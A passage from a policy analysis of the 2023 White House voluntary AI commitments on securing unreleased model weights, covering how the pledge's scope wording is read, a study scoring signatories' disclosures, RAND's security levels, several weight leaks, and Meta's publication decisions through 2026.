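3. If the weights get out, is the release unsanctioned?

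The signatories promised the pledge's specific protections, such as limits on staff access, only for in-scope models whose weights are unreleased. These protections are meant to prevent releases that the company did not approve. The White House defined few of the pledge's key words, so in some cases the pledge's coverage depends on how one reads those words.

### How powerful a model has to be

For the companies that signed in July 2023, the pledge covers models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine read this to mean that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. Tim Fist of CNAS said this excluded every model as capable as GPT-4 or less so.

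GPT-4 was therefore out of scope, because it helped define the frontier that a model had to exceed to be covered. Read strictly, the detailed part of the pledge did not oblige OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-4's weights, even though GPT-4 was one of the models most worth stealing in July 2023.

The companies promise in the pledge's opening line to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased" weights, without mentioning particular models. The scope clause applies only where the commitments do mention particular models, so OpenAI could be said to have made a general promise that covered GPT-4 and a detailed one that covered only stronger models. The difference probably mattered little in practice, since a company is unlikely to build a secure system for its next model and leave the current one out.

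The word "overall" also excludes narrow systems. Fist thought the commitments would not reach them, because they lack GPT-4's breadth however good they are at one task. His colleague Caleb Withers mentioned researchers who had adapted an AI drug-discovery tool to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool could be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a general chatbot, but it would not be more powerful overall, so the companies promised nothing specific about its weights.

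The White House also didn't name a test for comparing models or anyone to run it, so each company must judge for itself, which is hard when two models are close in ability. A company can't measure a model's final ability until training ends. The weights might pass GPT-4's level halfway through, and a company that waited for that final measurement before securing them would have left the early copies exposed.

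### Whether the frontier moves

The July wording compares a model with the "current" frontier and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples. "Current" could mean as of July 2023, which would fix the standard at those models, or as of whenever the question is asked, which would raise the standard each time a company releases a better model.

Commentators at the time had no reason to choose between reading the threshold as fixed at the models on the White House's list and reading it as rising with the state of the art. Kahn wrote that the commitments covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, and he named three of the models on the list. Both readings covered the same models that week, but they began to differ as soon as someone released a better model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, which could take years.

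If the threshold is fixed, the commitments cover more models every year. By 2026, a signatory would have to fully protect any unreleased model more capable than GPT-4 was in July 2023, even if the public could already download better ones. This seems excessive for a promise about frontier models.

The threshold rises as better models are released, which keeps the commitments on the most capable models but also lets a model drop out of scope without changing. If a company finishes a model in March that beats everything available, and a competitor releases a better one in May, the first model is no longer covered, even though a thief could do as much with it as before. Taken literally, the wording would also exclude an API-only model on the day its developer launched it, when its weights were most valuable, because it would then be one of the "currently released models" and can't be more powerful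 than itself.

The fixed reading fits the weight pledge better, partly because the White House named specific models and partly because that reading avoids this last result. But the White House introduced those names with "e.g.", which suggests that they were examples of frontier models rather than a fixed list. A company could prefer the moving reading in good faith.

### The September 2023 version

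For the eight companies that joined in September 2023, including Nvidia and Stability AI, the White House changed the scope clause, replacing the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The paragraph on weights stayed the same.

The change makes a large difference to a company that trails the industry. Suppose its best model scores 65 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its next one scores 72. GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023. Under the July clause, the company has no specific duty to protect the new model's weights, because the model is well short of the frontier. Under the September clause, it has to guard them until it publishes them, because the model beats the company's own previous best. The September clause therefore covered each new flagship from Nvidia or Stability AI, while Meta, the signatory best known for publishing weights,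 had promised to protect only models stronger than any the industry already had.

For a company that already leads the industry, the two clauses cover nearly the same models, because a model that beats the company's own best also beats everyone else's. If "current" means July 2023, the July clause can even be broader, because it covers a second-best model that outperforms GPT-4, while the September clause doesn't cover a model weaker than the signatory's own best.

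The White House did not explain the change in its September fact sheet. A likely reason is that the July clause would have exempted most newcomers from every commitment about particular models, since few of them were trying to outdo GPT-4. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set the two clauses side by side and criticised the commitments for often being vague. They also thought some promises suited some signatories badly, such as a promise to secure weights from a company that largely does not develop models. Such a company has almost no models for the September clause to compare.

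The word "produced" is also a problem. A company has produced a model once it has trained it, so a new flagship immediately becomes the most advanced model the company has produced, and it cannot exceed itself. The clause makes sense only if it compares a new model with the company's earlier ones. Even then, a company that trained a very strong model and kept it private would have no commitments specific to a slightly weaker successor, even if that successor was better than anything the company had released.

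The September document's introduction also has a new sentence, in which the companies recognise that AI developers' responsibilities depend on their role, and that they will manage risks according to each system's capabilities. Nvidia or Stability AI could cite it to justify lighter security for a less capable model. So the pledge covered more models for the September companies, but may also have given them more freedom to decide how much protection each one needed.

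### "Proprietary" and "unreleased"

The pledge's opening line refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights". This could mean only weights that are both proprietary and unreleased, or any weights that are either one.

The two-group reading would cover Llama 2 even after publication, because Meta still claimed to own it. But the companies also promised to limit access to people whose jobs require it, and Meta can't do that with a file that anyone may download. The paragraph under the opening line also supports a narrower reading, because it promises to protect "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope" and doesn't mention "proprietary" weights. Coverage therefore depends mainly on whether the weights are unreleased, rather than on who owns them.

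The word "unreleased" is harder to interpret for API-only models, because customers can use the model while its weights stay private. In ordinary language, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the White House used the word the same way when it listed GPT-4 among the "currently released models" in its scope clause. If "unreleased model weights" means the weights of unreleased models, OpenAI's promise to protect a model's weights would end when customers first got access to the model.

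That reading is hard to accept. The launch leaves the company with as much to protect as before. In its fact sheet the White House also wrote about the weights themselves being released, which suggests that "unreleased" describes the file and not the product. The better interpretation is that an API-only model has been released and its weights have not. (Somebody who insisted on the other meaning could still bring these weights back in through "proprietary", by treating the opening line as covering two groups.)

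It is less clear whether the pledge covers weights shared with a limited number of outsiders. Meta gave the original LLaMA to approved researchers, one of whom allegedly leaked it, according to Kahn. Once the first researcher received a copy, Meta was no longer the only holder, but the public still could not lawfully download the weights. It would be sensible to treat such weights as unreleased, since otherwise a company could escape the pledge by sending its weights to a single university. The company would then have to apply the rule limiting access to people "whose job function requires it" to outside researchers, although it was not written with academics in mind.

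### Which releases are unsanctioned

Thefts, leaks and mistakes, such as uploading the wrong file to a public website, are clearly unsanctioned, while a launch that the chief executive has approved is sanctioned.

In the cases in between, whether a release is sanctioned depends on who has authority to approve it, which the pledge leaves to the company. If the chief executive publishes a model against the safety team's recommendation, the company has sanctioned the release, because the chief executive can overrule the safety team. The release would be unsanctioned if a product manager published the same weights without asking anyone, although the dangers to the public would be the same.

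### Four cases

The table shows how the three questions apply to four cases. Its scores are for MMLU and HumanEval, the programming test. The scores for Llama 2 and the original GPT-4 come from Meta's Llama 2 paper, and the others come from the comparison Meta published when it launched Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Developers run these tests in slightly different ways, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

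| Model and date | Scores (MMLU, HumanEval) | In scope? | Weights unreleased? | Effect of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, when Meta signed on 21 July 2023 | 68.9 and 29.9, against 86.4 and 67.0 for GPT-4 | No | No, public since 18 July | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B, just before its release in July 2024 | 88.6 and 89.0, against 88.7 and 90.2 for GPT-4o | Yes by the frontier of July 2023; probably not by that of July 2024 | Yes | If in scope, Meta must guard against theft and leaks but may publish |
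| GPT-4o, OpenAI's API-only successor to GPT-4, after its launch in May 2024 | 88.7 and 90.2, against 86.4 and 67.0 for GPT-4 | Yes by the frontier of July 2023; doubtful if the frontier moves | Yes | If in scope, OpenAI must go on guarding the weights after launch |
| A new flagship from Nvidia or Stability AI, before publication | The company's previous best is the only comparison that counts | Yes, if it beats that model | Yes | The company must guard the weights but may publish |

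Llama 2 meets neither the scope condition nor the release condition, and its scores are too far below those of the frontier models for any reading of the wording to change that. Nick Clegg of Meta had also played down Llama 2's capabilities in an interview for Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023). The weights of the delayed 34-billion-parameter version were still unreleased when Meta signed, but the detailed promise did not cover that version either, because it was smaller and generally weaker than the 70-billion version, which was itself behind the frontier.

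Llama 3.1 405B is the hardest to classify. It was better than the models the White House had named a year earlier and roughly level with the best models of its own time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored just below Llama on MMLU (88.3) and above it on HumanEval (92.0), so their order depends on the test. If the pledge's frontier moves as new models are released, Meta could reasonably have concluded that the pledge did not require it to specifically protect the weights of its largest model in the weeks before launch.

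The pledge does not stop the company from publishing its weights in any of the four cases. The pledge's scope affects only how carefully a company must guard its weights before publishing them.

### The sentence about intended release

Only one sentence on weights, in the fact sheets, covers deliberate releases. In it, the companies agree that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Fist identified it as the only reference to open-source AI in the July announcement. He added that many of the other safety and security promises lose much of their value if companies may publish frontier models.

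The sentence records an opinion that the companies share, while the neighbouring sentences record what they "commit to" do. If the sentence does bind them, somebody has to consider the risks, but this could be a board of outside experts or the manager in charge of the launch. Nobody has to reach a particular conclusion or write anything down.

Three companies could publish models after very different reviews and all meet the pledge's wording, because each intended the release and considered the risks. The first might spend six months on tests by independent biologists and security specialists. The second might hold a one-hour meeting at which a manager asks whether anyone has concerns. The third might run careful tests, learn that the model gives real help to people who want to make a biological weapon, and publish it anyway because a competitor is about to do the same. Only a company that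 gave the matter no thought would fall short of the wording, and outsiders would have difficulty proving it.

Meta would easily meet the condition for Llama 2, which it had red-teamed, but meeting it means little. Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that an uncensored version of one of the Llama 2 models appeared online within a day of the release. Meta could have foreseen this, weighed it, published anyway and still met the condition.

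The phrase "security risks" is also vague. Its sentence follows one about hackers and insiders, so a company could read it as risks to its own systems rather than misuse by the public. The broader meaning, which includes misuse, is more natural because publishing weights poses little risk to the publisher's servers, but the White House didn't specify it.

For a model in scope, an internal review would not be enough, because the separate promise on red-teaming also requires outside testers. A company that published such a model after only a one-hour meeting would satisfy the fact sheet's sentence on weights but break the promise on testing. For a model out of scope, as Llama 2 was, a company has no specific duty to test, and only the sentence on weights applies.

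### What officials said at the time

No White House official appears to have said publicly in July 2023 whether the administration wanted the pledge to apply to open release. The closest statement came from Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, two days before the announcement (transcript in Aspen Security Forum, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The moderator asked Prabhakar how worried she was about large open-source models that anyone could use almost without restriction, and what could constrain their use. She replied that she would have called the spread of AI "democratisation" as a venture capitalist and "proliferation" at the Defense Department, and that both were true. She said every system, whether open-source or proprietary, should be safe and effective before its developer releases it, but admitted that nobody yet had the tools to know when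 a model met that standard.

This is much stricter than asking companies to consider the risks. If the White House had written it into the commitments, Meta would have needed evidence that a model was safe before publishing the weights. But Prabhakar was describing what she thought everyone wanted, and she did not mention the pledge. Her answer shows that at least one senior official was thinking about open release that week, so the White House is less likely to have overlooked it. It doesn't show whether officials asked the companies for a stricter commitment and didn't get one, or never asked.

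Other officials spoke in general terms. In Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), White House chief of staff Jeff Zients promised to use "every lever" of the federal government to enforce the commitments and said legislation was also needed. He told Axios (2023) that he wanted to know how rigorous the companies' security protocols were. He doesn't discuss companies that publish their weights in either report.

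In August the Associated Press asked Prabhakar whether any of the commitments had been harder to get. According to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023), she answered that market realities limit how far individual companies can go, but did not name a commitment. Her answer would fit almost any other disagreement as well as it would fit a failed attempt to restrict open release.

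Senator Mark Warner was more explicit in letters he sent to the heads of all seven companies on 16 August (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023). He told each that their company did not seem inclined to extend the commitments to its less capable models or to those it had released as open source. He urged the companies to apply every commitment to their less capable models, and asked for further commitments on licence terms and on monitoring after release.

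Warner was right about the open-weight models of summer 2023, which were out of scope because they were too weak. But the scope clause does not exempt open-weight models. If Meta had built a model more capable than the existing frontier models and planned to publish it, the pledge would have committed the company to external red-teaming, a public report and secure storage until release.

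## How well signatories protected their unreleased weights

Companies that signed the pledge could publish their model weights, but they promised to protect them until then. Outsiders can do little to check whether they kept this promise, because the companies never agreed to describe their security publicly and the White House did not arrange inspections. Most of the evidence comes from leaks and from what the companies chose to disclose.

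### What the companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison of the signatories' public conduct with their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on each one, using only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Three of the indicators concern weights. A company could earn a point for each of these measures:

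- storing and working with the weights in a secure environment, with controls that protect the weights in particular
- running a programme to detect insider threats to its models or AI services
- limiting access to the weights to staff who need it for their work

The promise to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property has no indicator of its own, perhaps because it describes how companies should regard the weights more than what they should do to protect them.

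Wang and colleagues looked for evidence first in each company's main documents, such as technical reports and safety policies. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more, and checked the sources it suggested. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest until they agreed. They attributed the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail the companies published.

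Where an indicator depended on a particular model, the researchers judged the company by its flagship, meaning its most prominent or most capable model.

| Company | Flagship in the study | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No |
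| Amazon | Nova | Yes | No | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | No | No | No |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | One for each company | No | No | No |
| Palantir | AIP, a software platform | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | Yes, by default |

OpenAI earned its points by describing secure research environments and an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic had written that it was introducing two-party controls, which stop any employee from acting alone. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also indicated that the company had an insider risk programme. Anthropic missed the third point because the policy mentioned access management tools but did not specifically connect them to weights.

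Wang and colleagues were equally strict with some smaller companies. Cohere had written that only employees who needed its cloud infrastructure for their role could use it, and Inflection restricted access to its data and code. Wang and colleagues accepted neither measure as a limit on access to weights. IBM and Nvidia both sell security services to clients, but neither clearly stated that it used them to protect its own models.

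They seem to have been more lenient with Google and Amazon. They explain Google's point by saying that it gives access only to necessary personnel for business purposes. This explanation is close to what Cohere had written and does not mention weights. Amazon got its point for describing how it protects weights on AWS, the cloud service it sells to clients. A one-point difference between two companies is therefore weak evidence that one disclosed more than the other.

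The overall pattern is more reliable. Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The next lowest was the commitment to reward outsiders who report faults, at 34.4%. The five companies that earned points on weights through their own disclosures were all among the first seven signatories, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Meta was the only forum member to score zero on weights.

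### The study's two averages

Wang and colleagues report an average score for weight security of 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results, a difference due entirely to Palantir.

The researchers scored sixteen companies on three indicators, for a maximum of 48 points. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, which makes eight points, or 16.7%. This matches the abstract, where the researchers list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. But in their detailed tables, they gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Including those points raises the total to eleven, or 22.9%.

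The same three points explain why Palantir's overall score is 36.7% in the text and 47% in the table of individual scores. The results text also gives the higher average alongside the statement that eleven companies scored zero and none received full marks. That statement is true only if Palantir has no points.

Wang and colleagues did not correct this discrepancy in the version published in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The abstract still has 17% and the results have 22.9%.

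Neither way of scoring Palantir is satisfactory, because giving it zero implies that it failed to protect weights it may not have, while giving it full marks credits it with security that nobody checked for. Leaving Palantir out gives eight points out of 45, or 17.8%. Scale AI raises a similar problem. The study represented it by Donovan, a product for military and intelligence planning, but gave it zero without applying any default. The main finding, that weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments, holds in every version.

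### Meta's zero

Meta scored 66.7% across all 30 indicators, the same as Amazon, so a general reluctance to publish documents does not explain its zero on weights. The scorers based the zero on Meta's October 2023 reply to the British government, in which the company restated the weight pledge. They found that Meta did not specifically describe security practices for the weights of its Llama models. They also found that Meta intended to set up detection of insider threats, but they found no evidence that it had done so.

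The study's explanation for denying Meta the point on access is identical to the one in the row above. It mentions only insider threat detection, so someone apparently copied it from that row. The study therefore never explains why Meta lost the point on access.

The study's finding on insider threats also overlooks part of Meta's reply. Just before restating the pledge, Meta wrote that the computing environments in which it trains and evaluates AI models "are supported by a variety of insider threat detection programs". On a plain reading, that statement meets the study's written criterion that a company implements such programmes in relation to its models or AI services.

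The scorers may have wanted a statement about Llama in particular. They denied Amazon the same point because they found nothing specific to Nova, and denied it to Google because nothing clearly linked such a programme to Gemini. But the written criterion does not require a link to the company's flagship model, and Anthropic received the point for a programme that was part of a general security standard.

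Meta used the future tense when it restated the pledge, writing that it "will limit access" to the weights and "will have in place" a robust insider threat programme. The scorers took this as a sign that Meta had not yet acted. However, Meta was referring only to frontier models as the White House had defined them, and Llama 2 fell short of that definition. Meta may not have had any weights covered by the pledge in October 2023, in which case the future tense was accurate.

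The other two zeros are easier to defend. Meta described its environments as actively managed and physically secured, but that is probably true of most large data centres, and the study does not give credit for general good practice. Meta also did not state in the present tense who could access its weights.

If Meta received the insider point, its score on weights would rise from zero to 33.3%, level with Amazon and Google, and its overall score would rise to 70%. That would be fairer, but readers would still learn little about Llama, because Meta matched its insider programmes to the level of risk and did not say which level applied to an unreleased Llama model.

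### Missing disclosure and missing security

A zero in the study means the scorers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a company might have kept its promise without publishing any evidence. It might also have good reasons not to publish it, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief.

Suppose one company records every attempt to open its weight files and investigates the unusual ones, but never mentions this in public. It gets no point for its insider programme. A second company, whose weights are much easier to steal, has one part-time analyst who checks the records every few months. It gets the point because it describes this arrangement on its website.

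But the need for secrecy does not fully explain the low scores. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so companies can evidently disclose that much without obvious harm. A thief gains little from learning that OpenAI has a service for managing access. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making commitments like these on what they did about each one. Such a report could also show whether a company changed anything because of its promise. This is hard to establish for Meta, which claimed it had already been doing these things for years.

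Some companies have published general accounts of how they met the commitments. The researchers found that these often consisted of broad claims without proof, such as that a company was "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards" for its unreleased models. They preferred Anthropic's page listing each of its commitments and what the company had done about them, but they did not treat the page as proof that Anthropic had met their criteria.

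Meta may have scored low because a company that publishes its flagship model's weights has less reason to describe how it guards weights. Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, whose flagships in the study were also open-weight models, scored zero too. But so did Adobe, Apple and Inflection, which did not publish their flagships' weights.

Microsoft is the clearest exception. It earned two points out of three, although the study judged it by Phi-4, which belongs to a family of models whose weights Microsoft publishes. A company can therefore publish its flagship's weights and still score well.

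Microsoft's result also shows that the scores are only loosely tied to particular models. Both of its points came from a document it wrote for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, before Phi-4 existed. According to Wang and colleagues, the document described security controls for Microsoft's models, strict control over access to its AI technology, and records of access requests that the company used to spot unusual behaviour. These claims are about the whole company, and Microsoft probably had more valuable weights than Phi's in mind, since it also offered OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

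Meta's reply was for the same summit and also covered the company as a whole. Microsoft scored two points and Meta none because Microsoft's reply included a few sentences that Meta's lacked, and because the scorers apparently missed one sentence in Meta's.

The scorers also excluded press reports and leaked information, so that each company could control its score through what it published. This treats companies equally, but it means losing control of a model's weights cannot lower a company's score. Microsoft, for example, tied for the best disclosed record on weights even though one of its teams had published a model by mistake that year.

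### RAND's five security levels

Knowing that a company has an insider programme is not enough to tell which attackers it could stop. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, offered a scale for this in its report on securing model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them eight senior information security staff at frontier AI companies, and described five security levels according to the attackers a system could withstand:

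- **Level 1** can probably stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers.
- **Level 2** can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **Level 3** can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- **Level 4** can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
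- **Level 5** could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

RAND words level 5 more cautiously than the other levels because the most capable states can put great resources into the few targets they care about most.

The White House did not attach any such level to the pledge. Because the companies promised to detect insider threats, a company that fully achieved the pledge's aims would be at about level 3. Senior US officials had expressed fear in 2023 that China might steal American models, but protection against a determined effort by a major state requires level 4 or 5.

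The study's scores cannot be converted into these levels, because a company might have all three measures and still be unable to keep out a skilled criminal group. A company could announce which level it aims for and let an independent auditor test whether it meets it, without publishing the details of its defences. RAND considered some shared understanding of this kind necessary, because companies cannot responsibly disclose everything and a theft may have consequences far beyond the company.

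RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training. It cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, or work it out from the weights, and to pay for the computing power to run the model. RAND put that cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes.

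RAND also considered weights easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Most uses of a model do not require reading the whole file, so a company can keep it behind systems that are hard to copy from. The largest models also take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. Many of the models that signatories publish are smaller, so a copy would be harder to notice. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version of Llama 2 takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

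RAND left published models out of its analysis because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. It advised developers to base the decision to publish on whether a model's risks justify controlling access. It suggested that until someone has assessed those risks, a company could apply strict security by default to any model that might be dangerous.

### Secrets that remain after publication

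*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale from weights to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper to train. These can be worth more than any single model, because a rival that learned them could apply them to every model it trained afterwards. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

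The weight pledge does not mention such techniques, so it contains no specific promise to protect them. Meta can publish a Llama model and still have valuable secrets about how it made the model. Publication may reveal some of them, because outsiders can sometimes infer a developer's methods from the weights.

Techniques are also harder to guard because they are scattered across code, documents and conversations, and an employee can memorize an important one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. Experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit some of these, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Such attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

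The new report describes what a company would need at each level to protect its techniques, in addition to suitable security for its weights. At level 2, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, it needs an insider threat programme, because one knowledgeable employee may be enough for a complete theft. Levels 4 and 5 would change how people work, with isolated research facilities and restrictions on foreign travel, and companies might need government help to reach those levels.

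The White House asked for limited access and an insider programme, which belong to levels 2 and 3 in this scheme. The researchers considered level 3 achievable for an ordinary company, although staff would notice the constraints. By the end of 2024, however, Anthropic was the only signatory that Wang and colleagues credited with disclosing an insider programme. Meta would be a second if its statement counts.

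### Leaks and a withdrawn release

In the best-known cases, signatories lost control of weights through misplaced trust or a mistake more often than through a skilled attack. The first case was the leak of the original LLaMA in March 2023, after Meta had shared the weights with approved researchers. RAND counted LLaMA among the most capable models of its time and called the leak irreversible. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks of releasing the model and what it had done to prevent abuse.

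LLaMA leaked four months before Meta signed the pledge. The pledge's detailed promise would not have covered it anyway, since even its stronger successor, Llama 2, was out of scope. Meta lost control over who used the model and on what terms. The extent of any harm to the public is unknown. Any advantage the leaked model gave its users was brief, because Meta published Llama 2 in July for anyone to download.

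RAND's second, less certain example of a leaked leading model was one made by Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Mistral never signed the White House commitments.

In July 2023, Stability AI had a leak much like Meta's. It had given approved researchers early access to the weights of SDXL 0.9, an image generator, and the weights spread beyond that group. The company did not join the pledge until September, so it was not yet bound by it. It published the finished model, SDXL 1.0, later in July, so the leak brought public access forward by a few weeks at most.

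If the same leak had happened after Stability AI signed, the pledge would probably have covered it, because under the September wording a new model only had to outperform the company's own earlier ones to qualify. But the promised safeguards would have been of limited use. A company can watch its own staff for suspicious behaviour, but once it has sent the weights to a university, it depends on the university's security and on the honesty of everyone there who can open the file.

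Microsoft's case involved a premature release rather than a theft or leak. In April 2024 one of its research teams published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and soon withdrew them, explaining that it had missed a test for toxic output that Microsoft required before release. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and copies remained available.

Microsoft had signed the pledge nine months earlier, but WizardLM-2 was probably not in scope, because the team had presented its largest version as competitive with the leading closed models, not as better than all of them. If the model was in scope, it also matters whether its release was unsanctioned. It seems to have been, because the team apparently had no authority to publish the model without the test, even though it meant to publish it and everyone involved was acting in good faith.

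The safeguards in the pledge would not have prevented this mistake either. The people who published WizardLM-2 presumably needed its weights for their work, so limiting access to people with such a need would not have excluded them. An insider threat programme might not have flagged the release, since publishing models was part of the team's job. A rule that a second person must confirm that every test is complete before anyone uploads the weights would have been more likely to prevent it.

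The missed test probably cost the public little, because it concerned offensive text and not, for instance, help with weapons.

Of the models discussed here, Llama 3.1 405B has the strongest case for being in scope. Its weights reportedly appeared online on 22 July 2024, a day before Meta published them. Whether the detailed promise covered the model depends on whether it is compared with the frontier of July 2023 or July 2024. If the report was accurate, this was the kind of unsanctioned release that Meta had promised to make less likely, but the leak alone would not prove that Meta broke the pledge.

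Weights are also harder to keep secret in the final days before a large open release. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon offered Llama 2 at its launch, and to do so, a partner generally needs the weights in advance. Each partner adds staff and computers outside Meta's direct control. The pledge does not rule out such sharing, but the sharing is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it.

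The leaked copy of Llama 3.1 405B gave people about one day's head start. As with LLaMA and SDXL 0.9, the developer soon published the same model or a better one, which gave the public far more than the leak had. These cases support both the argument that a planned release limits what a thief can gain and the critics' view that deliberate releases matter more than leaks. However, the leaks did little harm only because the releases went ahead as planned.

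## Whether the pledge changed decisions to publish weights

The weight pledge left signatories free to publish their models, but it could still have made them more cautious about doing so. If it did, at least one signatory should have withheld, delayed or altered a model after July 2023 and cited the pledge as its reason. A decision made without any mention of the pledge would be weaker evidence, provided the pledge explained it better than anything else did.

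Companies don't always announce when they decide not to publish a model, so public statements may miss some cases. But a signatory that held back a model because of the pledge would have had good reason to say so, to show the White House that it was keeping its word. If no signatory ever gave the pledge as a reason for holding back a model, it probably wasn't an important one.

*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkila, 2024), MIT Technology Review's first-anniversary review of the commitments, found some progress, particularly on red-teaming and on watermarks for AI-generated content. But Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead author on the marginal-risk paper, told the magazine that it was unclear what the commitments had changed, and whether the companies would have taken the same steps anyway. Transformer's anniversary review, *AI companies are falling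 short on their promises to the White House*, called adherence patchy.

Bommasani's question also applies to each decision about weights. Meta, the signatory best known for publishing weights, has withheld some too.

### Meta's decisions from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Announced Voicebox, which reproduces voices, without publishing the model or its code | The risk of misuse |
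| July 2023, before the pledge | Delayed the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 | Too little time for red-teaming |
| June 2024 | Published Chameleon without its ability to generate images | Remaining risks |
| July 2024 | Published Llama 3.1 405B | The benefits of openness, and doubts that secrecy would stop China |
| May 2025 | Postponed Llama 4 Behemoth | Reportedly too little improvement |
| April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights | Reportedly safety |
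| August 2026 | Published Muse Glimmer | A few companies should not control advanced AI |
| October 2026 | Offered Muse Wonder only through Meta's own services | None in the launch announcement |
| October 2026 | Published Muse Spark Open | Same as for Muse Glimmer |

None of these reasons refers to the White House commitments. The first two decisions came before the pledge, so it can't have caused them, but they show that Meta was already holding models back over safety.

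The pledge may have influenced Meta's release of Chameleon, a model that works with both text and images. Meta disabled the model's image generation before publication, explaining that risks remained. This fits the White House's statement that companies should release weights only after considering security risks. But it also fits what Meta did with Voicebox a year earlier, before that statement existed. Chameleon was also well short of the frontier, so the commitments about particular models did not cover it.

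Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence than Llama 2 of whether the pledge changed Meta's decisions, because a more cautious company would have hesitated most over its strongest model. Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed models, whereas Llama 2 had been clearly weaker. The pledge may have affected Meta in other ways, but it did not stop the company from publishing the weights of its most capable model of 2024.

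The Llama 4 models followed in April 2025, except for the largest, Behemoth, which has about two trillion parameters. Meta had planned to release Behemoth that month, but postponed it to June and then to autumn at the earliest. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report, Meta's staff doubted that the model was enough of an improvement to justify a public launch. If that is correct, the delay has a good explanation unrelated to safety or the White House.

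Meta's public position changed over the same year. In February 2025 it still wrote that "open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential", as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*. In July, two years after the pledge, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter on what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He attributed the need for care to the capabilities of future systems.

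### Muse Spark and its successors

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 on its website and in its app, with a private API preview for selected users. It was Meta's first flagship language model since the original LLaMA whose weights the company did not offer to the public. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as the first Meta model without open weights, but Meta had also withheld the weights of Voicebox.

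Meta presented its move away from publishing weights as temporary. Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also said the company planned to open-source future versions.

eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported in August that Meta had cited safety concerns when it declined to publish Muse Spark's weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives some support to this account. Before adding safeguards, Meta judged that the model was likely to be high-risk in chemistry and biology. With the safeguards in place, it judged the remaining risk acceptable for use inside Meta AI, the company's assistant. This conclusion covered only a model on Meta's own servers.

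Meta resumed publishing model weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that Meta used the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as OpenAI had for gpt-oss.

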